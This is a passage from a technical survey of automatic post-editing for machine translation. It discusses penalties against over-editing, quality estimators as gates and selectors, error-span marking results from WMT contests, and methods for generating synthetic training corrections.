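They then had GPT-5.2 first classify each draft as needing editing or not, and correct only those that did. It marked 192 of the 200 drafts for editing, including 48 of the 54 that the human post-editors had left unchanged. TER fell slightly to 36.75%, still far worse than with no correction. These tests show that GPT-5.2 edited too much, but they don't show whether its changes moved the text towards its own style.

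### Penalties for new words

The simplest remedy inside the model is to make new words harder to choose. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz did this in 2016 with the third term of their scoring formula:

f(t, m) = –(number of words in *t* that do not occur in *m*)

Here *t* is the proposed correction and *m* the draft. Ignoring capitals, the correct post-edit of the German sentence about the gifts has three words that are missing from the draft ("Wird", "er" and "ins"), so *f* is –3. Deleting "mein" or moving a word adds no penalty. The penalty therefore discourages insertions and substitutions but not deletions or changes in word order. A matching penalty for dropped words wouldn't work during decoding, because the missing words aren't known until the sentence is finished.

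The penalty lowered TER by 0.92 points on the development set.

Lopes, Farajian and colleagues (2019), in *Unbabel's Submission to the WMT2019 APE Shared Task*, made two changes to this idea. They exempted words from the source as well as the draft, so that the corrector could freely copy names, and they made the strength of the penalty adjustable. At each step, the score of a candidate word *v* becomes

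score(v) = log P(v) – c, if *v* is in neither the source nor the draft
score(v) = log P(v), otherwise

The best value of *c*, the conservativeness penalty, was 1.5. A new word therefore has to be about e^1.5, or 4.5, times as probable as a word from the source or draft to replace it. Suppose the correct word is "ins", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 and the draft's "in" 0.2. "Ins" scores log 0.6 − 1.5 = −2.01 and "in" scores log 0.2 = −1.61, so the model keeps "in" even though "ins" is three times as probable. If "in" had a probability of only 0.1, it would score −2.30 and the model would change it to "ins".

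On the development set, the untouched drafts had a TER of 15.08%. The corrector raised this to 15.65% without a penalty and lowered it to 14.84% with *c* set to 1.5. Lopes and colleagues chose *c* on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new text. Their full system tied for first place in 2019, but they didn't measure the penalty's contribution on the test set.

### What does a penalty cost?

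A penalty blocks good corrections along with bad ones. Wijesiri and colleagues measured the overall effect on seven sets of drafts, using a stricter penalty that exempts only words from the nearby part of the draft:

adjusted P(v) ∝ P(v) × e^(–λd)

Here *d* is 0 if the word occurs in that part of the draft and 1 if it doesn't. Raising λ moves the corrector from free editing towards plain copying. The corrector in every row is Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, trained on human corrections. The figures are TER in percent:

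| Drafts | Untouched | Corrected, no penalty | Corrected, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala literature | 24.98 | 25.85 | 24.98 |
| Sinhala news | 7.93 | 7.91 | 8.12 |
| Sinhala Wikipedia | 14.89 | 14.88 | 14.45 |
| Sinhala mathematics and health | 24.30 | 24.99 | 24.09 |
| Sinhala, from a weaker translation system | 59.19 | 56.89 | 55.21 |
| Marathi | 22.93 | 22.24 | 21.73 |
| Tamil news | 20.57 | 21.77 | 20.68 |

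In four of the seven sets, the penalty beat both the untouched drafts and free correction. For Sinhala literature and Tamil news, it only undid the harm, and no value of λ clearly beat copying the draft. For Sinhala news, every penalty made the results worse, probably because most of the edits there were simple repairs to punctuation and spelling. The penalty adds less than 5% to the running time, but finding the best λ takes a full pass over the data for each value.

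The same search can show whether a corrector has learned anything useful. If TER falls below the baseline at some λ, at least some of the corrector's edits help. If TER only approaches the baseline as the corrector copies more, the edits do more harm than good, and Wijesiri and colleagues advise using the drafts unchanged until the training data is more consistent.

Relaxing the penalty whenever the model was confident did worse on Sinhala literature, where two versions gave a TER of 25.37% and 25.72%, compared with 24.98% for the fixed penalty. The model gave its correct edits an average probability of 0.81 and its needless ones 0.80, so its confidence couldn't separate them. The gap was wider on the weaker system's drafts, at 0.84 and 0.77. That may be one reason the fixed penalty helped there, since it still allows edits that the model scores far above the draft. An external quality estimator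 could provide a separate signal.

### Training a corrector to leave text alone

Another approach is to teach restraint during training. Lopes and colleagues gave each triplet a weight of

weight = 1 – TER

so a triplet whose draft needed no change had a weight of 1, and one with a TER of 40% had a weight of 0.6. This seems backwards for a system that has to learn corrections, because the examples with the most errors count least. Their reasoning was that a corrector for very good drafts mainly has to learn to make few edits. They had no time to test the weighting separately.

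In *Effort-Aware Neural Automatic Post-Editing*, Tebbifakhr, Negri and Turchi (2019) put a label in front of the source and draft to indicate how much editing was needed. During training, the corrector could learn to copy drafts with one label and heavily revise drafts with another. For a new draft, the system has to predict the label. Their best English–German entry lowered TER by 0.47 points, but they could not improve the English–Russian drafts, which were better to begin with. Their main English–Russian entry raised TER from 16.16% to 19.34%.

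Wijesiri and colleagues had their Sinhala model predict how much editing each draft needed before correcting it. About 21% of the literary drafts needed minor edits, but the model predicted this for only 0.1%. It labelled most of the drafts that needed minor edits as needing major ones.

Examples of unchanged drafts may help a prompted model a little. When Wijesiri and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 five worked examples, including two that left the draft unchanged, its TER fell from 37.51% to 34.93%. That was still about six points worse than leaving the drafts alone. Examples chosen for their similarity to each new sentence gave a TER of 37.92%, slightly worse than using no examples. The prompt told GPT-5.2 to follow the post-editors' style in these examples, and about 69% of the training post-edits made more than trivial changes.

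### Correctors that change too little

Correctors can also under-edit, leaving errors that a person would have fixed. *LangMark* compared language models with professional linguists on marketing texts in seven languages, and every model made fewer edits than the linguists. Many of the drafts were fluent but wrong in context. In one German draft, a business "pitch" became the word for tar. The linguists had glossaries and other reference material that the models lacked, which may explain part of the gap.

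*LangMark* measures how well each model found the segments that needed work:

recall = segments changed by both model and linguist ÷ segments changed by the linguist

precision = segments changed by both model and linguist ÷ segments changed by the model

If a linguist changed 60 segments and a model changed 40, including 30 of those 60, recall is 50% and precision is 75%. Unlike edit precision, neither measure depends on whether the model's changes were good.

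GPT-4o had high precision and low recall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the other way round. These are their TER scores, along with those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which made the fewest edits of all the models:

| | German | Italian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched drafts | 31.26 | 14.61 | 74.15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.43 | 14.81 | 71.59 |
| GPT-4o | 30.91 | 14.25 | 69.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.90 | 20.57 | 75.66 |

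Claude's number of edits was closer to the linguists', but it often changed segments that needed no edits, and it made all three sets of drafts worse. Gemini made fewer edits, which kept the damage small in German and Italian, but GPT-4o did better in all three languages.

The twenty examples in each prompt helped GPT-4o in all seven languages but made Claude worse in five. In Italian, Claude's TER was 18.24% without examples and 20.57% with them. Each example paired an English segment with its final translation and left out the draft, so it showed how the text should read but not how much of the draft the linguist had kept.

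In the Sinhala study, Gemma both under-edited and over-edited. It copied 143 drafts (71.5%) word for word in a sample of 200 literary sentences, although Wijesiri and colleagues state that every one needed an edit. (They also describe the sample as the sentences from the GPT-5.2 test, 54 of which needed no edit, so one of the descriptions must be wrong.) Only eight of Gemma's outputs matched the human post-edit, and seven of those were punctuation fixes.

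Counting tokens across the whole literary test set gives a similar picture:

| What Gemma did | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Copied a correct token | 64.5% |
| Copied a token that needed changing | 29.0% |
| Changed a correct token | 5.2% |
| Made the right change | 1.2% |

It missed far more errors than it fixed, and its needless changes outnumbered the right ones by more than four to one.

NLLB-600M, a translation model from Meta trained on the same corrections, changed more of the drafts than Gemma did. It left only 48% of the 200 drafts unchanged, but matched the human post-edit in just five cases, compared with eight for Gemma. Over the full test set, it raised TER by 5.80 points, compared with 0.87 for Gemma. Even with a strong penalty, its output was 4.61 points worse than the untouched drafts.

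### Is restraint enough?

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the better entries of 2023 changed fewer sentences and also had higher edit precision. The 2019 contest helps to separate the two. These are the main entries of four teams on its 1,023 English–German sentences:

| Team | Changed | Improved | Worsened | Edit precision | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbabel | 366 | 187 | 110 | 63% | 16.06 |
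| Pohang University | 207 | 127 | 41 | 76% | 16.11 |
| Imperial College and Sheffield | 72 | 29 | 35 | 45% | 16.84 |
| Dublin City University | 368 | 116 | 169 | 41% | 17.29 |
| Untouched drafts | – | – | – | – | 16.84 |

Unbabel's and Dublin's systems changed almost the same number of sentences, but Unbabel's had the lowest TER in the contest, while Dublin's made the drafts worse overall. The Imperial and Sheffield system, which had a copying mechanism designed to prevent needless corrections, changed only 7% of the sentences and still worsened more than it improved. Pohang's system made far fewer changes than Unbabel's, and a larger share of them were improvements, but it improved fewer sentences in total. The results of these last two systems were not significantly different.

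When the drafts are poor, a corrector can change nearly everything and still do well. The Huawei system that won the 2020 contest was based on Unbabel's design but had no penalty or other safeguard against over-editing. It changed about 90% of the German drafts and produced one of the largest gains on record.

Simply making fewer changes can only bring a harmful corrector back towards the do-nothing baseline. If Korea University's 2023 system had made a random half of its changes, it would have improved about 76 sentences and worsened about 82, so its edit precision would have been about the same. To beat the baseline, it needed to leave out more bad edits than good ones.

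The Sinhala results show how little the number of edits reveals about their quality. In the table below, a positive number in the last column means that Gemma's edits moved a changed sentence away from the human post-edit on average:

| Sinhala drafts | Sentences changed | Average TER change in those sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | 23.6% | +6.3 |
| News | 37.7% | –0.9 |
| Wikipedia | 41.6% | –1.1 |
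| From a weaker translation system | 79.8% | –3.2 |

Gemma changed the smallest share of sentences in literature, the only one of the four sets where its edits did more harm than good.

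## Can a quality estimator tell a corrector when and where to act?

The Sinhala corrector's own confidence couldn't separate its good edits from its bad ones. A quality estimator is a separate model, so it may detect mistakes that the corrector misses. Padmanabhan credits a 2018 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues with describing three ways to combine an estimator with a corrector. As a gate, the estimator scores each draft and sends only the poor ones to the corrector. As a selector, it compares the draft with the correction and keeps the better one. As a guide, it marks the words in the draft that the corrector should change.

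### One sentence through each

The German question about the gifts, with its draft "Die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken?", is again the example. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a gate sends every draft with a quality score below 0.80 to the corrector. The corrector would revise a draft that scores 0.55, but a draft that scores 0.92 would go straight to the user, so the corrector could not make it worse.

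A selector runs after the corrector has written its version, here "Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken?" If that sentence scores 0.88, it replaces the draft. If the corrector had written "verkaufen" ("sell") instead of "schicken" ("send") and the sentence had scored 0.40, the user would get the draft.

A guide labels "in" and "mein" as wrong and the other words as right. The corrector can then keep "die Geschenke" and "Haus schicken?" and write new words around them. The labels can't show that "Wird er" is missing, because they only mark words that are in the draft.

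A gate saves computing time by skipping good drafts, but it can't stop the corrector from making a poor draft worse. A selector can reject such a correction, but only after the corrector has processed every sentence.

### Choosing between the draft and the correction

Huawei's late entry to the English–Marathi contest used COMETKiwi as a selector (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *HW-TSC's Participation in the WMT 2023 Automatic Post Editing Shared Task*). On the development set, the drafts had a TER of 22.93%. The corrector alone lowered it to 21.12%, and adding the selector lowered it to 20.51%, so the selector contributed about a quarter of the total gain.

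The full system gained much less on the test set, where, even after selection, it worsened almost as many sentences as it improved. Yu and colleagues also point out that the corrector learns nothing from the selector's choices.

A short calculation, again not from the literature, shows how accurate a selector has to be. Suppose a corrector improves *a* drafts and worsens *b*, by equal amounts, and the selector picks the better version with probability *p*. The net number of improvements is *a* – *b* without the selector and *pa* – (1 – *p*)*b* with it. The selector helps only if

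p > a ÷ (a + b)

The right-hand side is the corrector's edit precision. If a corrector improves 60 drafts and worsens 40, a selector that is right 70% of the time keeps 42 of the improvements and 12 of the bad edits, which raises the net gain from 20 to 30. A selector that is right 55% of the time lowers the net gain to 15 because it discards too many good corrections. Selection is therefore most useful for correctors with low edit precision. A corrector with an edit precision of 85% benefits only if the selector is right more than 85% of the time.

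COMETKiwi is not especially good at this kind of choice. Lavie and colleagues measured how often estimators agreed with a human annotator on which of two translations of a text was better, or whether they were equally good. Over 14 language pairs, the COMETKiwi model that Huawei had used agreed 48.4% of the time. An estimator that never saw the source agreed 49.4% of the time, and GEMBA-v2, which prompts GPT-4.1 mini, agreed 53.3% of the time. These figures are not values of *p*, since "equally good" is a third answer. The organisers had also chosen difficult texts, which may have lowered agreement. But the translations came from different systems. A draft and its correction may be harder to compare, since they may differ by only a word or two.

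Some of an estimator's errors are also systematic. One set of test cases for the 2025 contest contained translations that started faithfully and then drifted into fluent but irrelevant text, and COMETKiwi often scored them highly. Another set contained pairs of translations that differed only in a worker's gender, which the source didn't specify. Most estimators preferred the masculine version overall. A selector with that preference would tend to reject a correction that changed a masculine form to an equally valid feminine one.

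### Skipping good drafts

There is less direct evidence for gates, but the same 2025 contest shows how well estimators recognise very bad translations. The organisers counted a translation as catastrophic if a human annotator gave it less than 10 out of 100. They then chose the cut-off for each estimator that best separated catastrophic translations from the rest, measured by the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

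Here precision is the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic, and recall is the share of catastrophic translations that the estimator flagged. These are the F1 scores in percent for translation from English:

| | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
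| Estimator that sees only the source | 76 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

The Serbian results are the most encouraging. Many systems had written Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and Claude 4 caught most of the catastrophic translations, though a program that checks the alphabet could also catch that fault. The high Arabic scores are less impressive. An estimator given only the source text reached 76%, probably because so many translations were catastrophic that flagging nearly everything worked well. In Russian, even the second annotator did no better than the source-only estimator. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the organisers chose the cut-offs on the test data.

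A gate for a modern translation system has the harder task of separating flawless drafts from slightly flawed ones. GPT-5.2 failed at this when it acted as its own gate for the Sinhala drafts.

### Protecting the words that are right

A guide can work by protecting good words instead of pointing out bad ones. *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* does this while the corrector is generating its output:

1. An estimator labels every word of the draft as right or wrong.
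2. A program joins neighbouring right words into protected phrases.
3. The corrector builds several candidate sentences at once, and the search sorts them by how many protected words they contain. A candidate can continue freely or start a protected phrase, but it must finish any phrase it starts.
4. Only a candidate that contains every protected phrase can become the final correction.

The table compares this method with several alternatives, using TER in percent on sets of 1,000 drafts translated from English:

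| Method | German | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched drafts | 19.06 | 47.43 | 22.93 |
| Ordinary corrector | 18.91 | 21.48 | 19.39 |
| Corrector with protected phrases | 18.26 | 19.62 | 17.95 |
| Corrector also trained to estimate quality | 18.45 | 19.75 | 18.30 |
| Both together | 18.04 | 19.20 | 17.53 |
| Detector–corrector | 18.40 | 19.93 | 18.92 |
| Penalty on new words | 18.38 | 19.41 | 18.16 |
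| Random choice among likely words | 18.43 | 19.46 | 18.18 |

Protecting phrases lowered the ordinary corrector's TER by 0.65 points in German, 1.86 in Hindi and 1.44 in Marathi, all statistically significant. Relative to the corrector's unguided gain, protection helped most in German, where the drafts were best, raising the improvement from 0.15 points to 0.80. In Hindi, the corrector had already removed 26 points of error without guidance.

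Quality estimation can also be part of the corrector's training. Deoghare (2023) reports that this approach gave gains of 0.46 points for German and 1.09 for Marathi, and that combining the two tasks more closely gave larger gains. Protected phrases alone did slightly better in all three languages, and the two methods together did best.

The detector–corrector, a 2024 design by Deguchi and colleagues, first predicts what kind of edit each draft word needs, then writes the correction guided by those predictions. It beat the ordinary corrector by 0.51 points in German, 1.55 in Hindi and 0.47 in Marathi.

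However, two methods that use no estimator came close. The penalty on new words from the 2019 Unbabel system beat protected phrases in Hindi and trailed them by 0.12 and 0.21 points in the other two languages. Choosing each word at random from the 25 or 30 most likely did almost as well as the penalty, though that result may look better than it should because the number of candidate words was the best of several tried for each language. Still, much of the improvement over the ordinary corrector evidently doesn't require knowing which words are wrong.

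Perfect labels wouldn't add much either. When the program used the true labels instead of the estimator's, TER fell by a further 0.52 points in German, 0.19 in Hindi and 0.64 in Marathi. Even when the labels mark exactly which words to keep, the corrector still has to find the right replacements for the others.

### How well can estimators find errors?

The 2025 contest also tested error marking directly, in 16 language pairs. Systems had to mark the exact stretch of text that contained each error and label it as major or minor. Lavie and colleagues scored the marks character by character:

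precision = correctly marked characters ÷ all characters the system marked

recall = correctly marked characters ÷ all characters the human annotator marked

A correctly placed mark with the wrong severity earned half credit. The organisers pooled the counts for each language pair, computed F1, and averaged it over the pairs. The best entry was GemSpanEval, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Google had trained on error annotations from earlier contests. Its average F1 was 13.47%, with a precision of 27.68% and a recall of 10.87%.

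For 14 of the pairs, the organisers scored a second set of human annotations in the same way and give its average as 47.48%. The 14 scores they list actually average 40.0%. GemSpanEval averaged 13.0% on the same pairs, so the gap is large either way, but it varies a lot by language:

| Translation from English into | Best main entry | Second annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 35.4% | 93.4% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 20.6% | 78.0% |
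| Icelandic | 22.3% | 38.2% |
| Ukrainian | 9.0% | 36.9% |
| Chinese | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Japanese | 10.1% | 12.0% |

In Maasai and Arabic, annotators often marked the whole text as wrong, for instance because it was in the wrong dialect, and people can easily agree on where such an error starts and ends. In Chinese and Japanese, the two sets of human annotations agreed with each other only slightly more than the best entry agreed with the first set.

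*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) argues that counting characters is the wrong way to score error marks, because long errors count for more than short ones. If an annotator marks a 200-character sentence and a five-character number as errors, a system that finds only the sentence gets 98% recall despite missing half the errors. The paper's alternative method pairs each of the system's marks with at most one human mark, scores the overlap within each pair, and weights every error equally.

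The choice of measure can change the results substantially. AIP, an entry that used OpenAI's reasoning models, averaged 6.6% precision on the English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese texts when scored by characters. Its precision rose to 35.2% under the alternative measure, partly because that measure ignores severity.

Perrella and colleagues also warn that the second human score for 2025 may be too high, because the same person may have annotated a translation twice. They therefore used older test sets in which three different people had marked every translation. One set of marks served as the standard, and they compared the other two with four language models:

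| Test set | F1 of the two human annotators | F1 of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| English–German 2022 | 43.6% and 41.3% | 31.1% |
| English–Chinese 2022 | 27.5% and 30.0% | 29.9% |
| English–German 2023 | 36.7% and 38.2% | 32.4% |
| Chinese–English 2023 | 39.8% and 42.1% | 40.0% |

The best model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, both from 2025, so newer models may do better. Models were close to human annotators in two of the four sets and clearly behind in the other two. But the human scores were also low, and a perfect guide may not exist when competent annotators disagree this much about where the errors are.

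### What wrong marks do to a corrector

If a corrector edited only marked text, and the marks had GemSpanEval's average precision and recall, they would cover about 39 characters for every 100 characters of real error. About 11 of the marked characters would be errors and 28 would be correct text. Even if the corrector repaired every marked error perfectly, it would leave about 89 of the 100 wrong characters in place, and it could spoil the 28 correct ones. With the second annotator's marks, it could repair about 41 of the 100 but could also change about 63 characters that the first annotator had accepted. These figures are rough because they use averages over very different languages, and the half credit for severity makes the marks look slightly less accurate than they are.

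When phrases are protected, the more harmful mistake is labelling a wrong word as right. If the estimator wrongly labels "in mein" as right, every word of the German draft becomes part of one protected phrase. The corrector can still add "Wird er" at the front, but it has to keep "mein", even if it would otherwise have fixed it. It also can't insert a missing word inside a protected phrase. Labelling a good word as wrong does less harm, because the corrector may still keep it.

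The estimator in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* was evidently accurate enough for protection to help on balance. It had been trained on labelled words for each language pair, and the drafts came from the same contests as its training data. The systems in the 2025 contest had to handle 16 language pairs and longer, deliberately difficult texts.

A prompted language model can leave marked text unchanged, which limits the damage from wrong marks but also the benefit of correct ones. In the 2025 correction task, the Gemma baseline that edited drafts used error marks from xCOMET and produced no average gain. In the error-marking task, where it could also use a reference translation, the same version of xCOMET had an F1 of 24.8% for Icelandic and between 5% and 12% for the other five languages in the correction task. Gemma's edits helped most in Icelandic, but Icelandic also had weaker drafts, so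 better marks may not be the reason. The edits still helped slightly in Ukrainian, which had the least accurate marks.

### From correcting errors to finding clean translations

In 2026 the evaluation contest kept error marking and quality scoring but replaced correction with detecting error-free segments. WMT (2026) defines a segment as error-free if human annotators give it a score of at least 85 and mark no errors in it. Errors include problems of style or register and failures to follow instructions that came with the text.

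Systems receive only the source and the translation, and output true or false. WMT supplied no training data for the task. By default, it also converts entries from the other two subtasks into true-or-false answers, so a system built to mark errors can compete at detecting clean text.

The main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient. With "positive" meaning error-free, and with TP, TN, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, it is

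MCC = (TP × TN – FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the annotators, and 0 means no better than chance. WMT chose this measure because it expected one class to be much larger than the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments are error-free. A system that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but has an MCC of 0 by convention. Another system accepts 100 segments, of which 60 are really error-free. It is right 92% of the time, which looks hardly better, but its MCC is

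(60 × 860 – 40 × 40) ÷ √(100 × 100 × 900 × 900) = 0.56

WMT lists uses for such a detector in translation companies' production systems, in filtering training data for language models, and in automated post-editing. In post-editing, it would determine which drafts skip editing. A false positive would leave a flawed draft uncorrected, and a false negative would send a good draft for needless editing.

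WMT gives no reason for dropping the correction subtask, but its October 2026 programme, as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, still includes a set of test cases for fine-grained error correction. The programme also lists the organisers' findings paper on the evaluation contest, subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". That conclusion covers the contest as a whole, so it doesn't establish that small models are good at recognising error-free translations.

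## Where do training corrections come from?

Most public collections of human post-edits hold between 10,000 and 28,000 triplets, and the 2020 contest supplied only 7,000 per language. Neural correctors trained from scratch need millions, so researchers have found several ways to produce triplets without post-editors.

Translation companies produce human post-edits every day, but Chatterjee points out that they are usually confidential. A few larger collections are public. The software maker Autodesk released between 30,000 and 410,000 segments per language from its user manuals, all with drafts from phrase-based systems. *LangMark* has more than 200,000 triplets with drafts from neural systems, about 30,000 for each of its seven languages.

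Human corrections also vary in quality. Post-editors may fix the same error differently, which gives a corrector conflicting examples. The post-edits for the 2015 contest came from crowd workers, and *eSCAPE* (Negri, Turchi and colleagues, 2018) suggests that unreliable corrections may be one reason nobody beat the baseline that year.

The table shows how each method could turn the sentence about the gifts into a triplet. Italics mark text that a person wrote. The first row is the original example, and the others are invented.

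| Method | Source | Draft | Post-edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | *Will he send the gifts to the house?* | Die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken? | *Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken?* |
| Round-trip translation | Will he send the gifts home? | Wird er die Geschenke nach Hause schicken? | *Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken?* |
| Existing translation | *Will he send the gifts to the house?* | Die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken? | *Schickt er die Präsente zum Haus?* |
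| Artificial errors | *Will he send the gifts to the house?* | Wird Lampe die Geschenke ins schicken? | *Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken?* |
| Language model correction | *Will he send the gifts to the house?* | Die Geschenke in mein Haus schicken? | Wird er die Geschenke ins Haus schicken? |

### Round-trip translation

For the 2016 contest, Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz created training corrections from good German text on the web. One phrase-based system translated the German sentences into English, and another translated the English back into German. They used the English as the source, the second German version as the draft, and the original German, the only real text of the three, as the post-edit.

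The contest covered software, so they first looked for German sentences that resembled software manuals. They trained one small language model on software text and another on general web text, scored a billion lines with both, and kept the 10 million that scored best on the software model relative to the general one. They had set up the translation systems for speed rather than quality, so translating these sentences twice took only about 24 hours.

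The resulting drafts needed far more editing than real ones. A second filter therefore looked for triplets that resembled the human ones:

1. It described every triplet by a list of numbers, such as its length, its TER and how often each type of edit occurred.
2. It removed synthetic triplets that lay more than 10% outside the range of the human ones.
3. For each human triplet, it selected the *n* most similar synthetic triplets that it had not already used.

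Similarity here means a small distance between the two lists of numbers, *x* and *y*:

distance = √[(x₁ – y₁)² + (x₂ – y₂)² + …]

Setting *n* to 10 gave about 4.3 million triplets with an average TER of 36.6%, while setting it to 1 gave 532,000 that needed about as much editing as the human triplets. With *n* set to 1, one pass over 12,000 human triplets could select at most 12,000, so the filter must have run many times, perhaps on separate portions of the data. Chatterjee and colleagues report that by 2018 the organisers were giving every team about 4.5 million of these triplets.

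The filter compares only the two German texts, so it can miss errors in the English. In the table, the first translation turned "ins Haus" ("into the house") into "home", which the second correctly translated as "nach Hause". The triplet still trains a corrector to replace "nach Hause" with "ins Haus", a change the English does not support. The corrector also learns to fix the mistakes of two hastily built phrase-based systems, which may differ from those of the system it will correct.

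Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz trained a single network that reads the draft, first on round-trip triplets and then on a mixture that included the human ones. It lowered TER on the development set from 25.14% to 23.37%. They give no score for the same network trained without the round-trip triplets, so we don't know how much those triplets contributed.

### Existing translations as post-edits

*eSCAPE* starts with texts that already exist in two languages, such as parliamentary debates, patents, medical documents and software manuals, so it doesn't need a machine-made source. Like the synthetic English–Marathi triplets, each of its triplets contains a real source, an existing human translation that serves as the post-edit, and a draft that nobody corrected.

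Negri and colleagues translated 7,258,533 English sentences into German with a phrase-based system and again with a neural one, which gave about 14.5 million triplets. For Italian they produced another 3.4 million with each system. They divided the sentence pairs into four parts and trained each system on three before it translated the fourth. Otherwise, the systems would have translated sentences from their own training data, and the drafts would probably have contained too few errors.

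The main weakness is that the human translator never saw the draft, so they had no reason to keep its words. In the table, the independent translation uses "Präsente" for "gifts", although the draft's "Geschenke" is just as good. Turning the draft into this translation takes six edits for seven words, a TER of 86%, compared with 62.5% for the real correction.

*Towards Semi-Supervised Learning of Automatic Post-Editing* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2022) quotes an example from *eSCAPE* in which the draft German translation of "How to choose the right trainee?" is "How bis choose the right Auszubildender?", which is still mostly English. The reference translation uses "Praktikant" for "trainee", so a corrector learns to replace "Auszubildender", a good translation, along with the English words. Triplets like this teach it to expect bad drafts and rewrite them heavily.

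Negri and colleagues trained correctors on these triplets alone and tested them on 10,000 others from the same collection. These are the BLEU scores:

| Drafts | Untouched | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| German, phrase-based | 36.76 | 38.15 |
| German, neural | 38.17 | 39.21 |
| Italian, phrase-based | 38.08 | 39.80 |
| Italian, neural | 41.01 | 42.15 |

All four gains are statistically significant, but they don't show that the correctors could imitate a post-editor. The test compared their output with independent translations, so a corrector could score higher by learning how those translators usually phrase things. The correctors had also trained on nearly all the sentence pairs, while each base system had trained on only three-quarters of them. Negri and colleagues did not have people rate the corrections.

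### Adding errors to good text

A program can also make training triplets by adding errors to a good translation. The damaged text becomes the draft and the original becomes the post-edit, so the source and post-edit are real. The draft and post-edit differ only where the program added errors, and the program can add as many errors as human triplets contain.

However, random errors rarely look like those of a translation system. In the table, a program replaced "er" ("he") with "Lampe" ("lamp") and deleted "Haus". A corrector can learn to fix such errors without learning much about mistranslation.

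Lee and colleagues tried to produce more realistic errors with a masked language model, a network that fills in hidden words. They trained it on *eSCAPE* to fill the gaps with a translation system's mistakes instead of the right words:

1. A program aligned each draft with the existing translation and hid words in the translation where the two differed.
2. It limited the number of hidden words to an edit rate drawn at random from the human triplets.
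3. The network learned to fill each gap with the word from the draft, using the English source as a guide.
4. To make new triplets, the program hid words in the same existing translations again, this time at the rates seen in human data, and the network filled the gaps.

For the gifts sentence, such a network might hide "ins" and write "in", which is a more likely translation error than "Lampe".

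To compare methods, Lee and colleagues trained the same corrector with different synthetic triplets, all based on the *eSCAPE* sentences. The table gives the average TER on the phrase-based English–German test sets from 2016, 2017 and 2018:

| Synthetic training triplets | Average TER |
|---|---|
| None (untouched drafts) | 24.49 |
| *eSCAPE* | 17.32 |
| Random errors | 17.55 |
| *eSCAPE* drafts, partly corrected by a machine | 17.57 |
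| Errors from a corrector trained in reverse | 17.74 |
| Errors from the masked language model | 17.28 |
| *eSCAPE* mixed with masked-model errors | 16.96 |

The more realistic errors beat random ones by 0.27 points, but their advantage over plain *eSCAPE* was not significant. The combination did best. For each sentence, it kept the *eSCAPE* draft if

|d – μ| ≤ 2σ

and otherwise used the artificially damaged text. Here *d* is the edit distance between the draft and the existing translation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edit distances in human triplets. This rule kept 58.5% of the *eSCAPE* drafts. Lee and colleagues compared several limits on the test sets themselves, which probably makes the best one look slightly better than it is. Still, mixing *eSCAPE* with any of the other three kinds of triplet also beat using either part alone.

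The masked model didn't always write plausible errors. For "What happens if I want to leave?", it produced "Was passiert geschieht, wenn ich ich zu gehen wollen", which has two verbs for "happens" and repeats the word for "I".

The type of error matters as well as the amount. In *Empirical Analysis of Noising Scheme based Synthetic Data Generation for Automatic Post-editing*, Moon, Park and colleagues (2022) damaged the English side of 108,000 Korean–English sentence pairs, trained correctors on them, and tested the correctors on drafts from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Replacing words worked better than a mixture of replacements, insertions, deletions and shifts. Replacing each word with another of the same part of speech ("gifts" with "tables", for example, but not with "quickly") worked better still, perhaps because the sentence keeps its structure. Shifting words gave the worst results.

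A corrector can also learn to fix only the kinds of errors in its training data. To reduce this risk, Moon and colleagues generated new errors for every training pass. *A Self-Supervised Automatic Post-Editing Data Generation Tool* (2021) varies the errors by replacing whole phrases or using synonyms.

Another approach leaves the words alone and disturbs the numbers that represent them inside the network. *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) gives the formula

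noisy vector = vector + strength × average size of the values × random noise

The noise grows with the values, so the network can't make it negligible by enlarging them.

### Sharing corrections between languages

When a language has few human corrections, a corrector may be able to learn from those in a related language. Hindi and Marathi use the same script and share much of their vocabulary and word order. In *Together We Can*, Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2024) trained one corrector for both, using 9,000 human triplets for English–Hindi, 18,000 for English–Marathi and 2.5 million synthetic triplets for each.

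| Training | Hindi TER | Marathi TER |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched drafts | 27.76 | 22.93 |
| Separate correctors | 20.85 | 20.58 |
| Separate, but starting from the other language's corrector | 20.59 | 20.25 |
| One corrector for both languages | 19.46 | 19.55 |
| The same, with language labels on human triplets only | 18.93 | 18.73 |
| The same, with language labels on all triplets | 18.35 | 18.19 |
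| The same, plus Hindi–Marathi triplets in both directions | 17.82 | 17.74 |

Training on both languages together worked much better than training on one and then the other. Adding a label that named the target language further improved results by more than a point, with almost no extra effort.

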